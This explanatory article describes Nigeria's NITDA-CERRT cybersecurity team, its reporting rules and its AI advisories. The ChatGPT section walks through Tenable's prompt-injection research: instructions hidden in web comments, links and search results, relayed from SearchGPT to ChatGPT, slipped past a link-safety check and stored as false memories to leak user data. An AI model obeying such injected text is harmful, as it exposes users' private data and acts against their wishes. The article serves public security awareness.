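# NITDA's cybersecurity team CERRT.ng and AI security in Nigeria

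## What CERRT.ng is and how it fits among Nigeria's cybersecurity bodies

CERRT.ng is the Computer Emergency Readiness and Response Team of Nigeria's National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA). Its own documents call it NITDA-CERRT. NITDA is the federal agency for IT policy and regulation, under the Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy. The team helps government bodies deal with break-ins and stolen data, and publishes warnings for everyone else. Since late 2025, several of those warnings have concerned artificial intelligence, including some about AI chatbots and others about malware called DeepLoad. NITDA also joined other agencies in endorsing international guidelines for secure AI development in November 2023.

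Teams like CERRT.ng are generally called CERTs, short for computer emergency response teams. A CERT receives reports of security incidents, works out what happened, helps the victim recover and warns others who may be next, but it does not prosecute anyone. Its warnings, called advisories, describe a threat or a flaw and recommend protective steps, which readers are free to ignore. Nigeria has a national CERT and several narrower ones, and it isn't always clear which a victim should call.

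### The charter

CERTs commonly publish a description of themselves in a standard format called RFC 2350. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, set out the format in 1998 so that anyone reporting an incident could find the same facts about any team: how to reach it, whom it serves, on whose authority it acts and what it will do. NITDA-CERRT (2025) issued version 2.0 of its description, the closest thing it has to a charter, on 8 September 2025.

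*About NITDA CERRT*, a page on the team's website, gives 2014 as CERRT.ng's founding year. The team is about as old as Nigeria's first National Cybersecurity Policy, which the government launched in December 2014, according to Osimen.

The team's mandate under its charter is to manage incidents that may affect the federal government, its ministries, departments and agencies, or "other stakeholders". Its constituency, the people it undertakes to serve, is much wider and includes the private sector and every citizen of Nigeria. But later in the charter the team describes itself as "a government CERT" whose work for ministries and agencies has an "extension to the private sector", and it warns that its help depends on how serious the incident is, who the victim is and what resources it has at the time. A ministry can probably expect hands-on help, while a shopkeeper with a hacked phone can mostly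 expect published advice.

In its charter, NITDA-CERRT attributes its existence to NITDA's mandate and the requirements of the "National Cybersecurity Strategy", but cites no section of any law. It also claims no power to give orders, such as telling an agency to take a compromised server offline.

The charter does not mention AI either, but two of its services bring AI within the team's work. Under "announcements", CERRT.ng sends out intrusion alerts, vulnerability warnings and advisories so that people can protect themselves before attackers exploit a new problem. Under "technology watch", it follows technical developments and the habits of intruders. A flaw in a chatbot that Nigerians use is a vulnerability like any other, so the team needed no new mandate to warn about one. The charter has no service for testing AI models, however. The remaining services are training, public awareness,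 security audits and periodic reports on the team's operations.

### What happens to a report, and how warnings get out

An organisation can report an incident at any hour through a form on the team's website, by email or by phone. During triage, the first stage, staff interpret the report, check whether an incident has occurred and how far it extends, rank it against other cases and look for links to ongoing attacks. During coordination, they sort evidence such as log files by sensitivity and notify other parties who need to know. During resolution, the team may analyse the compromised systems, fix the vulnerability the attacker used, repair the damage and help restore services.

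The team promises to treat all incident information as confidential, a sensible policy for a body that wants ministries to report when their systems have been compromised. It may pass details to other CERTs, technology partners or the administrators of affected systems, but only what they need to handle the incident, and it does not share personally identifying information without explicit authorisation. It asks people to encrypt anything sensitive with its public key.

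CERRT.ng posts its warnings on X, and newspapers and broadcasters report them. In December 2025, for example, Channels Television ran a story on a warning about a flaw in ChatGPT. The team's website should hold the permanent copies, and its homepage advertises a "comprehensive library" of advisories. In May 2026, however, the homepage displayed only one item, titled "Child Advisory" and numbered CVE-234-10. CVE numbers identify software flaws in a worldwide catalogue and begin with a four-digit year, so this item looks like a placeholder. Readers who want to check the exact wording of a warning often have to rely on a journalist's account.

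On the same homepage, NITDA-CERRT claims more than 1,000 resolved incidents, more than 50 partner organisations and a 99.9% response rate. These are the team's own figures, given without a time period or a definition of "resolved". If the 1,000 incidents span 2014 to May 2026, that is a little over 80 a year. The caption beneath the response rate reads "Incident acknowledgment within hours", so the rate measures only how reliably the team answers its messages. The periodic reports mentioned in the charter would be the natural place to support these figures.

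### The other bodies

CERRT.ng is easily confused with the national team, ngCERT (Nigeria Computer Emergency Response Team), which belongs to the Office of the National Security Adviser (ONSA). According to the Council of Europe's *Cybercrime policies/strategies*, ngCERT coordinates information sharing across the country, manages incidents of national interest, gives technical support to sector teams and acts as Nigeria's contact point for other countries.

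ngCERT publishes advisories too, so the two teams overlap here. The homepage of ngCERT has carried a list of 28 dated advisories, running from July 2023 to November 2025. They concern malware such as Cobalt Strike and Necurs, holes in Windows, Zoom and Fortinet products, and phishing. None of the 28 titles mentions AI. The list may not be complete, but it suggests that CERRT.ng has taken up a subject that the national team had largely left alone.

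ONSA does more than run ngCERT. PRNigeria (2024) reported that the 2024 amendment to the Cybercrimes Act left ONSA with the power to coordinate all security and enforcement agencies under the Act and with responsibility for the national cybersecurity strategy and policy. In a separate order, the Federal Government directed ONSA to write a plan to protect critical information infrastructure, the systems that sectors such as transport, food and emergency services depend on.

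The Nigerian Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, launched a team for its own sector, NCC-CSIRT, in 2021. (CSIRT stands for computer security incident response team, another term for a CERT.) PRNigeria (2021) linked the launch to that year's National Cybersecurity Policy and Strategy, which requires each sector to set up a team and offer services to the organisations in that sector.

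The Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC) enforces the Nigeria Data Protection Act of 2023. It deals with whether organisations protected people's personal data and what they owe those people after a leak. It is not a CERT and is not responsible for stopping intruders. NITDA laid the groundwork for data protection rules before the NDPC existed, according to NDR's *FG to Enhance Cybersecurity to Safeguard Digital Rights*.

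### The 72-hour rule

Section 21 of the Cybercrimes Act requires anyone who operates a computer system or network, public or private, to report attacks on it. Under the original 2015 Act, victims had to report directly to ngCERT within seven days of the event. Under an amendment that President Bola Tinubu signed in February 2024, they report to ngCERT through a sectoral CERT or a sectoral security operations centre, a unit that watches networks for intrusions. They must now report an attack within "72 hours of its detection", as Adesokan quotes the amendment in *Nigeria Cybercrimes (Prohibition, Prevention, etc.) Act Amendment*.

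Lawyers differ on when the 72-hour reporting period starts. *The Cyber Crimes (Prohibition, Prevention, Etc.) (Amendment) Act 2024*, a briefing by the law firm Templars, counts from when the threat occurs. Alade, Bella and colleagues (2025), in *Fintech 2025*, count from detection, as Adesokan does, and put the fine for failing to report at 2 million naira. Detection is the better-supported reading. It is also more workable, because intruders can be in a network for weeks before anyone notices and can report them.

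It is not fully settled whether CERRT.ng is one of the sectoral teams through which a report must pass. Adesokan thinks it is, and describes the NITDA and NCC teams as "sector-based" teams that existed before the amendment. The charter's reference to the national strategy fits this reading, because the duty to set up sectoral teams comes from the 2021 policy. Sectoral teams also appear in an earlier national policy, apparently the one from 2014. Its text provides for a coordination centre to regulate them and, as the Cyber Policy Portal records, for a single national CERT as "a central coordinating unit".

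Other evidence suggests that CERRT.ng is not a sectoral team. It describes itself as a government CERT, never a sectoral one, and its charter does not mention ngCERT, section 21 or the 72 hours. The law firm Folegal also reads the amendment as placing sectoral teams under the "administration and control" of the national coordination centre, whereas CERRT.ng answers to NITDA and the communications ministry. The most reasonable conclusion is that CERRT.ng acts in practice as the sectoral team for government, if government counts as a sector. Neither the charter nor Adesokan mentions an order that formally gives it that status.

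The amendment also changed section 41, which now requires public and private organisations to route their internet and data traffic through the sectoral operations centres. Adesokan sees a benefit, since a centre that monitors many networks can spot an attack spreading between them. But the arrangement also creates a single point of failure and could easily be used for surveillance. Adesokan also worries that ngCERT cannot be impartial while ONSA supervises it, and recommends clear guidelines on what to report and how.

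### An example: stolen accounts at a ministry

Suppose that at nine on a Monday morning a ministry's IT staff find that an intruder has copied forty employees' passwords and a file of citizens' names, addresses and identity numbers. The logs show that the break-in happened three weeks earlier.

The ministry should contact CERRT.ng first, and do so that morning. CERRT.ng is the team responsible for helping ministries, and it can start triage while the evidence is fresh. Staff should phone or send an encrypted message, because the intruder may be reading their email.

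The legal report to ngCERT comes next. Section 21 covers events "liable to hinder the functioning of another computer system or network" (Folegal's paraphrase). The ministry would be unwise to assume that copying a file falls outside this definition when passwords have been stolen, because employees reuse passwords and many of their accounts give access to systems that other agencies run. Counting from detection, the deadline is nine o'clock on Thursday, but on Templars' reading it passed more than two weeks ago, so there is good reason to report before Thursday.

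If CERRT.ng is the sectoral team for government, the report made in the Monday call may already be on its way to ngCERT. But the charter does not commit CERRT.ng to forwarding reports. The ministry should ask CERRT.ng to confirm in writing that it has passed the report on, and should also send ngCERT a copy itself, which takes only one email.

Because the breach involves personal data, the ministry must also report it to the NDPC. Section 40 of the Nigeria Data Protection Act sets a separate 72-hour limit for this, starting when the organisation becomes aware of a breach likely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A breach of names with identity numbers surely qualifies. This deadline also falls on Thursday morning. Where the risk to people is high, as it is here, the ministry must also tell the affected citizens immediately, in plain language, and advise them on how to protect themselves.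 The ministry therefore has to make three official reports and issue a public notice for one break-in, and it has to identify these requirements while its systems are still insecure.

In April 2026, the Corporate Affairs Commission, Nigeria's company registry, had security problems with its digital systems. Peoples Gazette's *Cyber Threats* (2026) carried a statement in which NITDA announced joint measures with the registry. NITDA also directed all ministries and agencies to assess their security, fix weaknesses, keep backups and report breaches promptly. The published account doesn't mention CERRT.ng or specify who should receive the agencies' reports.

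### Attempts at better coordination in 2026

The communications minister, Bosun Tijani, had by then proposed a council to coordinate this work. On 1 April 2026, the Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy's *FG Signals Collaborative Effort Toward a National Cybersecurity Coordination Council* (2026) described a "non-statutory" council that would advise the government and help companies and agencies share information about threats. NITDA would host its secretariat, and the ministry would consult ONSA. The council was later named the Nigerian Ministerial Advisory Council for Cybersecurity Coordination (NG-MACC).

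Press reports conflict on whether the council exists, but those saying the government inaugurated it in Abuja are almost certainly wrong. Olorunfemi, in *FG inaugurates advisory council to coordinate cybersecurity efforts*, a News Agency of Nigeria story, reported the inauguration, and Peoples Gazette's *FG inaugurates advisory council to coordinate cybersecurity efforts* (2026) ran the same account on 22 April. BusinessDay had announced the meeting beforehand as a stakeholder session towards setting up a council. Canice, in *Nigeria to Form Multi-Stakeholder Council to Combat Rising Cyberattacks*, written for the state broadcaster Voice of Nigeria, called it the inaugural session and added that the ministry planned at least two more before it formally inaugurated the council. NDPC's *A Unified Defense* still called the council "proposed" after the second session, held in Lagos on 3 June,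 where the NDPC's head had represented the minister.

The Lagos meeting produced the most detailed plan. According to THISDAY's *FG Charts Roadmap for National Cybersecurity Coordination Advisory Council* (2026), Tijani, the minister, would chair a 21-member executive council with a private-sector co-chair and report to the president. NITDA's director-general would be the council's secretary. Kasim Sodangi, a ministry adviser, said private-sector members would outnumber officials (Akinwunmi, *Cybersecurity*, Channels Television, 2026). The ministry planned to choose members in June and July and inaugurate the council in September, but as of early December 2026 there is no known report that it did so. The council may have started work without publicity, though it would have little reason to, since it is meant to build trust between government and industry.

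The sessions at least showed why shared information would help. In April, Tijani put the number of cyberattacks on Nigeria at 4,200 a week. In June, the NDPC's head, Vincent Olatunji, said one occurs every 39 seconds, which would be about 15,500 a week. The second figure is almost four times the first, and neither account of these remarks includes a definition of an attack.

A new council could also duplicate existing authority, because Nigeria already has a Cybercrime Advisory Council. ngCERT's *Members of the Cybercrime Advisory Council* lists 23 government bodies, including NITDA, the NCC and ONSA, and only six seats for industry groups and civil society. Tijani said at the April session that the new council would align with existing efforts rather than duplicate them. In its June presentation, the ministry listed "strengthening rather than duplicating existing authorities" among the points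 on which it wanted consensus, which suggests that it did not consider the matter settled.

The reply is only partly convincing. The new council would have a different make-up from the old one, and without a basis in statute it could not take powers away from ONSA or ngCERT. But it also could not tell the ministry in the example above which team to call. The National Cybersecurity Coordination Centre has a related problem. The 2021 policy called for the law to give it powers to coordinate cybersecurity and investigate breaches, but Templars notes that the 2024 amendment did not do so.

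Changes with legal force may come from elsewhere. In a speech on 27 October 2026, NITDA's director-general, Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi, called for a national cybersecurity architecture with minimum security standards for public and private organisations (Nnamani, 2026, *FG seeks national cybersecurity architecture to tackle AI threats*, The Sun). He argued that conventional defences are no longer enough on their own because criminals now use AI to fake voices, pictures and video and to manipulate people. NITDA was also considering a national cybersecurity policy and a rule on how much organisations must invest in security.

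That last item is odd, because Nigeria already has such a policy and ONSA is responsible for it. The current version dates from February 2021 and is due for review every five years, according to TheCable's *POLICY UNDRESSED*, so the next review is due in 2026. ONSA is also working on a larger document, the National Security Strategy of 2019. Two days after Abdullahi's speech, it inaugurated a 33-member committee to rewrite the strategy, with cybercrime among the threats to cover and a final draft due by 27 November, as Premium Times' *Nigeria Reviews National Security Strategy to Address Terrorism, Cyber Threats, Misinformation* (2026) reported. Unless NITDA and ONSA work together on the cybersecurity policy, the same organisations could face two sets of expectations.

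Abdullahi said that NITDA was working with ONSA and the National Assembly to review the Cybercrimes Act. The review may matter more to CERRT.ng than any council. A single clause naming CERRT.ng as the sectoral team for government and requiring it to forward reports to ngCERT would settle where a ministry should send its report and whether that report meets the 72-hour deadline. Nnamani's account contains no date for a bill.

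## Warnings about the use of AI chatbots

On 7 December 2025, CERRT.ng issued an advisory about how attackers could use ChatGPT against its users. On 3 October 2026, it issued another about office workers who paste confidential material into chatbots. Nigerian news sites reproduced much of the wording of both.

### Hidden instructions

TheCable's *NITDA warns of ChatGPT vulnerabilities that could cause data exposure* quotes the first advisory at the greatest length. CERRT.ng warned of seven flaws in "GPT-4o and GPT-5 models", two of the AI models that ran ChatGPT at the time. An attacker could hide instructions in a web page, a comment or a link, and ChatGPT might carry them out while browsing, searching or summarising. This could expose the user's private data, distort ChatGPT's answers or make it take actions the user hadn't requested. According to Nairametrics, the team addressed its advice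 to individuals, businesses and government institutions.

Security researchers call this technique indirect prompt injection. A prompt is the text that a person gives an AI model, and the injection is "indirect" because the attacker never interacts with the victim's chatbot. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a blog post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a harmless example. A recruiter asks an AI system to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview. The system may well do so, although the recruiter didn't want it to.

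Prompt injection can happen because the model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one run of text. It then builds its answer by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Nothing in that process reliably marks the request as an instruction and the CV as material to assess. Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker typed database commands into a web form. Programmers fixed it by making databases treat form input as data, never as a command. David C thinks that prompt injection may never have an equivalent fix, and advises developers to limit the damage the model can do if an attack succeeds.

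That post appeared on 8 December 2025, the day after the Nigerian advisory. It supports CERRT.ng's most important technical point, that language models "still struggle to reliably separate genuine user intent from malicious data".

### What Tenable found

Tenable, an American cybersecurity company, found the seven flaws and described them in *HackedGPT*. ChatGPT used a second model, SearchGPT, to read web pages. SearchGPT had no access to the user's "memories", the notes about a person that ChatGPT keeps between conversations. A hostile web page should therefore have been able to deceive only a model without access to private information.

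Tenable's researchers found that hostile instructions could pass from SearchGPT to ChatGPT despite the separation between them, because SearchGPT's answer became part of the conversation that ChatGPT processed before each reply.

Three of the seven flaws let an attacker feed instructions to ChatGPT. The instructions could be in a comment under an article that the user wanted summarised, in a link that the user clicked, or on a site that ChatGPT found while answering an ordinary question. In the last case, the victim did not have to click on anything. The other four flaws made an attack more harmful once it had begun, by letting the attacker pass instructions from SearchGPT to ChatGPT, hide them from the user, get past a check on unsafe links, and store instructions in memory so that they persisted in later conversations.

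The researchers tested the flaws on their own websites. They set up blogs with dummy content, left a comment containing instructions and asked ChatGPT for a summary. They also built a site about a joke team called the LLM Ninjas. When they asked ChatGPT about the team, it found the site and followed the instructions there. They then combined the flaws into four demonstrations. In one, ChatGPT added a link to a malicious site at the end of its summary. In another, it leaked private information after the user sent a follow-up message. The most worrying demonstration used a false memory to make ChatGPT leak data with every later reply.

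Tenable did most of this work on GPT-4o and confirmed that several of the attacks, though not all, still worked on GPT-5. It published the memory demonstration only for GPT-4o. CERRT.ng's statement that the seven flaws affected both models was therefore slightly too broad, though The Hacker News (2025), a trade publication, had described the findings the same way. Tenable did not report any real victims.

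### What OpenAI had fixed

OpenAI had patched some of the flaws by the time Tenable published, but other attacks still worked against GPT-5, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Hack ChatGPT Memories and Web Search Features*. Neither SecurityWeek nor Tenable gave a full list of which flaws had been patched and which attacks still worked, though Tenable's separate notices on individual flaws provide some of this information.

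The flaw involving a clicked link has the clearest history. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) includes a dated log of the exchanges with OpenAI. Tenable reported the problem on 15 April 2025, and OpenAI announced on 30 April that every user had the fix. Tenable noticed on 6 May that the problem remained, and OpenAI reported further protections on 11 July.

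Tenable recorded no fix for three other flaws. It told OpenAI about the weak link check on 10 December 2024, according to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025). On 30 December it sent full reports on the search flaw, described in *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* (2025), and the memory flaw, described in *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*. In March 2025 Tenable was still asking OpenAI for updates on all three. Tenable's logs end there, so OpenAI may have fixed some of the flaws later that year.

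CERRT.ng was also slow to issue its advisory for a team that aims to warn people before attackers exploit a new problem. The findings were in the trade press by 6 November 2025, when Mitchell (2025) reported them in *Seven ChatGPT flaws expose user data to attack, Tenable warns*, and the advisory followed 31 days later. Tenable had released its notice on the search flaw on 24 March, more than eight months before the advisory. It would be harsh to expect a small team to catch every technical notice from every security company, but a month's delay after the news coverage is harder to excuse.

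### Would the advice have worked?

CERRT.ng gave three pieces of advice, and they vary a good deal in quality.

CERRT.ng told organisations to "limit or disable browsing/summarisation of untrusted sites". An IT department can do this if its ChatGPT plan lets administrators switch off web access. Someone with a personal account has less control, because ChatGPT may search the web without being asked. The bigger difficulty is that trusted sites can also contain malicious instructions. Tenable's researchers planted instructions in a comment section, and an attacker could do the same under an article in a respected newspaper. An employee who asked ChatGPT to summarise that article would be at risk despite following CERRT.ng's advice.

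A better rule would be to keep private information out of any conversation in which ChatGPT reads the web. David C similarly recommends that when a model processes text from a stranger, developers give it no more access than the stranger would have.

The advice to enable memory only when necessary is the best of the three. ChatGPT's memory was on by default, so many people had it without choosing it, and anyone could turn it off without help from an IT department. With memory off, an attacker has fewer stored facts to steal and nowhere to leave lasting instructions, but the current conversation is still exposed. Someone who had already visited a malicious page would also need to check the saved memories and delete anything suspicious, a step that neither TheCable nor Nairametrics mentioned in reporting the advisory.

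The third piece of advice was to "regularly update and patch the GPT-4o and GPT-5 models", which almost nobody in Nigeria could do, because the models run on computers that OpenAI controls. When OpenAI fixed the clicked-link flaw, first for 1% of users and then for everyone, none of them had to install anything. Nairametrics' version refers to "deployed" models, so perhaps CERRT.ng had in mind companies that build OpenAI's models into their own products. Such a company can switch to a newer model, but several of the flaws were in the ChatGPT service around the model, such as its link check and the way its website displayed text, and only OpenAI could fix those. The advice seems to be standard guidance for ordinary software that someone applied to a chatbot.

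NITDA's director of corporate affairs, Hadiza Umar, repeated the warning the next day. The Whistler's *NITDA Warns Nigerians Using ChatGPT On New Security Flaws* and 365Daily's *Secure your data on ChatGPT, NITDA alerts users* both named the first model as "GPT-4.0" instead of GPT-4o. 365Daily also wrongly credited NITDA with finding the flaws. A link to Tenable's report would have prevented both mistakes and let technical readers look up the details.

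### Since the advisory

OpenAI has released newer models since December 2025, so a warning tied to GPT-4o and GPT-5 now looks dated, but the underlying weakness remains. Idowu (2026), in *OpenAI unveils lockdown mode feature to protect sensitive data*, reported for Premium Times that OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode in June 2026 to protect sensitive data from prompt injection. The feature is for people and organisations that want stricter control over how data leaves OpenAI's products, and it is also available to users of free accounts. Nigerian users can therefore do more to protect their data now than when CERRT.ng wrote its advice, but the team has published no known update.

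There is no other known CERRT.ng advisory from 2025 or 2026 about a flaw in an AI product. The most obvious gap concerns AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as sending email or moving files. Like a chatbot, a manipulated agent can give a bad answer or leak information it holds, but it can also act on the victim's accounts.

In March 2026 China's national computer emergency response team issued an urgent warning about OpenClaw, an AI agent that combined weak default settings with extensive permissions on the user's computer. Thailand's team, ThaiCERT, passed the warning on to the Thai public in *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026). In Nigeria the advice on agents came from the central bank. At a conference on 18 November 2026 its officials urged banks to limit what agents can access, because weak controls could expose connected payment systems as well as the banks themselves.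 EconoTimes reported these remarks in *CBN Officials Urge Nigerian Banks to Limit AI-Agent Access* (2026), relying on BusinessDay's account without a transcript to check it against.

### Confidential data in public chatbots

In an October 2026 advisory, CERRT.ng told organisations and their employees not to enter personal, classified or confidential information into public AI tools, naming ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot as examples. Entering such information is dangerous even if no attacker is involved. The fullest account of the advisory is *NITDA warns workers against feeding sensitive data into public AI tools* (Nnamani, 2026).

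If a civil servant pastes a list of pension applicants into a chatbot to alphabetize it, the list goes to the company that runs the chatbot. The company may store the conversation or use it to train later models, and the ministry no longer decides who sees the names or for how long. Storage is probably the greater everyday risk, though training is perhaps more alarming. Stored chats can leak through a break-in or a stolen password, while a model rarely repeats a particular line of its training data. NCC-MITA's *Security Tips*, which gives Maltese officials' advice to the public, also stresses storage.

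How much of this happens depends on the provider, the type of account and its settings, so CERRT.ng also told users to review a tool's privacy terms before using it. Most people working to a deadline are unlikely to do so.

CERRT.ng warned that exposing personal data in this way could amount to a personal data breach. Whether it does depends largely on whether the employer had authorised the use and on what the provider may do with the data. If pasting the pension list counts as a breach and puts the applicants at risk, the ministry has 72 hours to notify the NDPC, just as it would after a break-in. The ministry may not know it has anything to report, because only the employee who pasted the list saw it happen. For classified material, CERRT.ng also warned of harm to national security and disciplinary action.

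The problem extends beyond ministries. Seven weeks after the advisory, *Foreign AI chatbots can expose Nigerian patients' medical records* (Alimi, 2026) reported experts' concern that Nigerian health workers were exposing patients' information to foreign technology companies by using those companies' chatbots at work.

CERRT.ng's most practical remedy is to remove identifying details from a text before giving it to a chatbot. An employee can anonymise the text, so that nobody can work out whom it concerns, or pseudonymise it by replacing names with codes that someone in the office can reverse. Anonymising is much safer, but it takes more than removing names, because a letter about "the only midwife in the village" still identifies her. Many tasks don't require identifying details. A clerk replying to a pensioner can ask for a polite letter explaining a late payment, and add the name and file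 number afterwards.

The team also told staff not to upload internal documents without specific authorisation, and to use only approved AI tools for official work.

### Approved by whom?

There is no known public list of AI tools that Nigerian ministries and agencies may use. In Nnamani's account, CERRT.ng did not name an approved tool or explain who approves them. Presumably each organisation is meant to decide for itself. Some may have done so internally, but employees at a ministry that has not are barred from the well-known tools and have no approved alternative. Many will probably keep using ChatGPT without telling anyone.

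An approved chatbot can still give staff access to sensitive data. Kayode Jaiyeola, a technology manager who oversees AI projects for regulated organisations in Britain, described one that had switched on Microsoft's Copilot for its staff before he arrived. With the right prompt, the assistant could access the payroll. In allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), Jaiyeola advised Nigerian companies to worry less about the tool than about what it can access. Copilot is also one of the four public tools that CERRT.ng named, so a list of product names would be of little use. A useful approval would cover the version, the account type, the kinds of data staff may enter and the files the tool can open.

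### Advice and rules

Some critics think Nigeria needs enforceable rules on AI much more than it needs warnings. In allAfrica's *Nigeria's AI Ambitions Vs. the Regulatory Void* (2026), an analysis from African Arguments, Adetokunbo Abiola mentions the October advisory, then describes harms that people could not prevent by being careful with chatbots. Angela Olusola, a mother of three with a small business, lost access to her bank account for two to three days after an AI system flagged a transaction as suspicious. She could not buy food, pay her fares or restock. Nigerian law gives people a right to object to automated decisions, but Abiola thinks they cannot enforce it in practice. NITDA's AI Code of Practice is still a draft.

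Abiola is right that advice cannot replace regulation, but that is not a reason for CERRT.ng to issue less of it. The team has no power to make rules, so its alternative to issuing a warning is to say nothing. It can publish an advisory on a Saturday, as it did in October, and reach shopkeepers whom no regulator will inspect. If the advisory contains a mistake, such as the advice to patch GPT-5, the team can correct it the same afternoon. A regulation about ChatGPT's memory settings would take far longer to write and might be out of date by the time it took effect. Speed is the best argument for voluntary advice, but that argument is weaker when the advice comes a month late.

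The criticism applies most strongly to the government's own staff, because NITDA can do more than advise them. The telecoms regulator's team, NCC-CSIRT, offers a model. On 30 October 2026 it published *Phishing Campaign Impersonating Official verifymydevice.gov.ng Device Verification Portal* (2026), a warning about fake websites. It advised the public on how to recognise the real site and ordered telecoms companies to block the fake ones within 24 hours.

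NITDA could require every ministry to name its approved AI tools by a fixed date through a directive like the one of April 2026, although it does not license ministries the way the NCC licenses telecoms companies. The minimum security standards Abdullahi proposed in October could extend the same requirement to private companies.

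## The warning about DeepLoad malware

On 6 May 2026, CERRT.ng warned Nigerians about DeepLoad, a program that steals passwords from Windows computers. Unlike the chatbot advisories, which were for people who use AI, this warning was about criminals who had apparently used it. CERRT.ng posted it on X as a "critical advisory", and Condia's *NITDA issues warning about new “Deepload” Malware* gives its title as "Deepload AI-Powered Malware actively targeting Nigerian organisations". The fullest quotations from it are in two news reports, Azubuike's (2026) *NITDA raises fresh cyber alert over AI-powered DeepLoad malware* and allAfrica's *Nitda Raises Alarm On Deepload Ai Malware Attacks, Proffers Solutions*.

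DeepLoad was a real threat, and some of the advice was very good. But calling it "AI-powered" overstates what researchers had found, and the news reports contain no evidence for "actively targeting".

### How an infection happens

An infection starts when someone opens a web page and sees a fake error message about a problem with their browser. To fix it, they are told to paste a command into Windows and run it. The command downloads the malware.

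This trick, called ClickFix, is older than DeepLoad. It emerged in early 2024, according to HC3's *ClickFix Attacks* (2024), an alert from the US health department. Microsoft's *Think before you ClickFix* (2025) reports that it was reaching thousands of devices a day by August 2025. The web page often copies the command to the visitor's clipboard automatically, so the visitor may paste it without reading it. BACS, the Swiss federal cybersecurity office, explains that victims in effect authorise the infection themselves, which gets the attacker past technical security measures.

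*DeepLoad Malware Pairs ClickFix Delivery with AI-Generated Evasion*, by McCabe and Currie of the American cybersecurity company ReliaQuest, is the main account of what happens next. DeepLoad unpacks its main part in the computer's memory, without saving it to disk, and hides it inside the Windows lock screen program, which few security tools scan. A separate password stealer is already running, so blocking the main program doesn't stop the theft. The stealer takes passwords saved in the browser, while a rogue browser extension captures others as the user types them.

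The malware also spread by USB drive. When someone plugged a drive into an infected computer, the malware copied more than 40 files onto it, disguised as installers for Chrome, Firefox and other familiar programs. Opening one on another computer could infect that computer too.

One computer that staff had cleaned became infected again three days later, although nobody had touched it. DeepLoad had left an instruction in Windows Management Instrumentation (WMI), a part of Windows that can run tasks automatically, and the usual cleanup doesn't check there. CERRT.ng said the malware could return "up to three days after apparent removal". That wording implies a three-day limit that ReliaQuest never claimed. A bank that saw nothing suspicious by the fourth day might wrongly conclude that its computer was safe.

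### From discovery to warning

The name DeepLoad first appeared in an advertisement. On 2 February 2026, a seller called MysteryHack offered a malware suite by that name on a criminal forum, according to *Cryptocurrency Stealer for Sale on Dark Web* (2026) by the security company ZeroFox. The suite was mainly meant to replace cryptocurrency wallet apps with counterfeits, and the seller claimed that it had made $7,000 in a week. ZeroFox did not mention AI and found no information about how the malware would reach its victims.

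ReliaQuest published its findings on 30 March. SecurityWeek's *New DeepLoad Malware Dropped in ClickFix Attacks* treats the program ReliaQuest found as the one MysteryHack was selling. That is probably right, since the names match and both involve a rogue browser extension, but McCabe and Currie mention neither the advertisement nor cryptocurrency.

Nigeria's national team, ngCERT, issued the next warning. NCC-CSIRT, the telecoms regulator's team, republished it (ngCERT, 2026). That copy has no date, but its number, ngCERT-2026-040008, suggests April. ngCERT's numbers seem to include the month, since an ngCERT notice on NCC-CSIRT's website about software updates released on 21 October has "10" in the same position. CERRT.ng followed on 6 May, 37 days after ReliaQuest, which was about as slow as its ChatGPT advisory had been. (TVC News dates the post to 7 May, but Azubuike and allAfrica both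 date it to 6 May.)

### What AI contributed

Traditional antivirus software scans files for patterns from known malware. DeepLoad hides a short piece of working code among thousands of lines that do nothing, so a scanner finds little to recognise. ReliaQuest thinks that AI wrote this filler.

McCabe and Currie have "high confidence" in that conclusion, but their published reasons are weaker than that phrase suggests. They argue that there is too much filler for a person to have written, and that its quality and consistency "likely point to AI". They also concede that "template-based tools are possible". These are ordinary programs that fill in a pattern repeatedly, and they too can produce thousands of consistent lines in seconds. Gen Digital, another security company, cautions that some rapidly changing malware comes from such tools rather than from a language model.

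There is better evidence of AI-written code in other malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published five days after CERRT.ng's advisory, describes CANFAIL, a program used against Ukrainian organisations. Its code contains comments explaining that certain blocks are unused. A human programmer trying to hide something would be unlikely to label the decoys, but an AI model asked for filler might. ReliaQuest published nothing comparable about DeepLoad, and it sells tools for detecting this kind of malware, which gives it a reason to make the threat sound new. AI probably wrote DeepLoad's filler, because by 2026 that was an easy way to produce it, but outsiders cannot check this from the two lines ReliaQuest printed.

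Even if ReliaQuest is right, "AI-powered" is a poor description. CERRT.ng wrote that DeepLoad "leverages artificial intelligence to evade antivirus detection", which sounds as though the malware uses AI while it runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes malware that does this, including PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code, and PROMPTSTEAL, which Russian government hackers used in Ukraine and which gets its commands from a language model. ReliaQuest found nothing like this in DeepLoad. It thought AI might also have helped write the attack code, but that too would have happened before the malware reached anyone's computer.

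Like CERRT.ng, CyberScoop's *Researchers say credential-stealing campaign used AI to build evasion ‘at every stage’* overstated ReliaQuest's finding. ReliaQuest had found evasion at every stage but was confident of AI use only in the filler code. Cybersecurity Dive reported more cautiously that hackers "may be using AI".

The AI label matters because it draws attention away from the weak point, a person pasting a command. That step needs no AI, and the defence is the same whoever wrote the code. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, supports this more generally. Unit 42 examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 of them on its customers' computers. Existing tools caught all 12. These figures stop in June 2025, well before DeepLoad, and come from a company that sells security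 products, so they cannot show how common such malware is now.

AI does speed up the attackers' work. ReliaQuest estimates that filler which once took days to build could now take an afternoon, so attackers can release new versions often. Lists of known malicious files and web addresses therefore go out of date sooner. Recording what programs do on a computer is a more durable defence, and CERRT.ng recommended it.

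### Was anyone in Nigeria infected?

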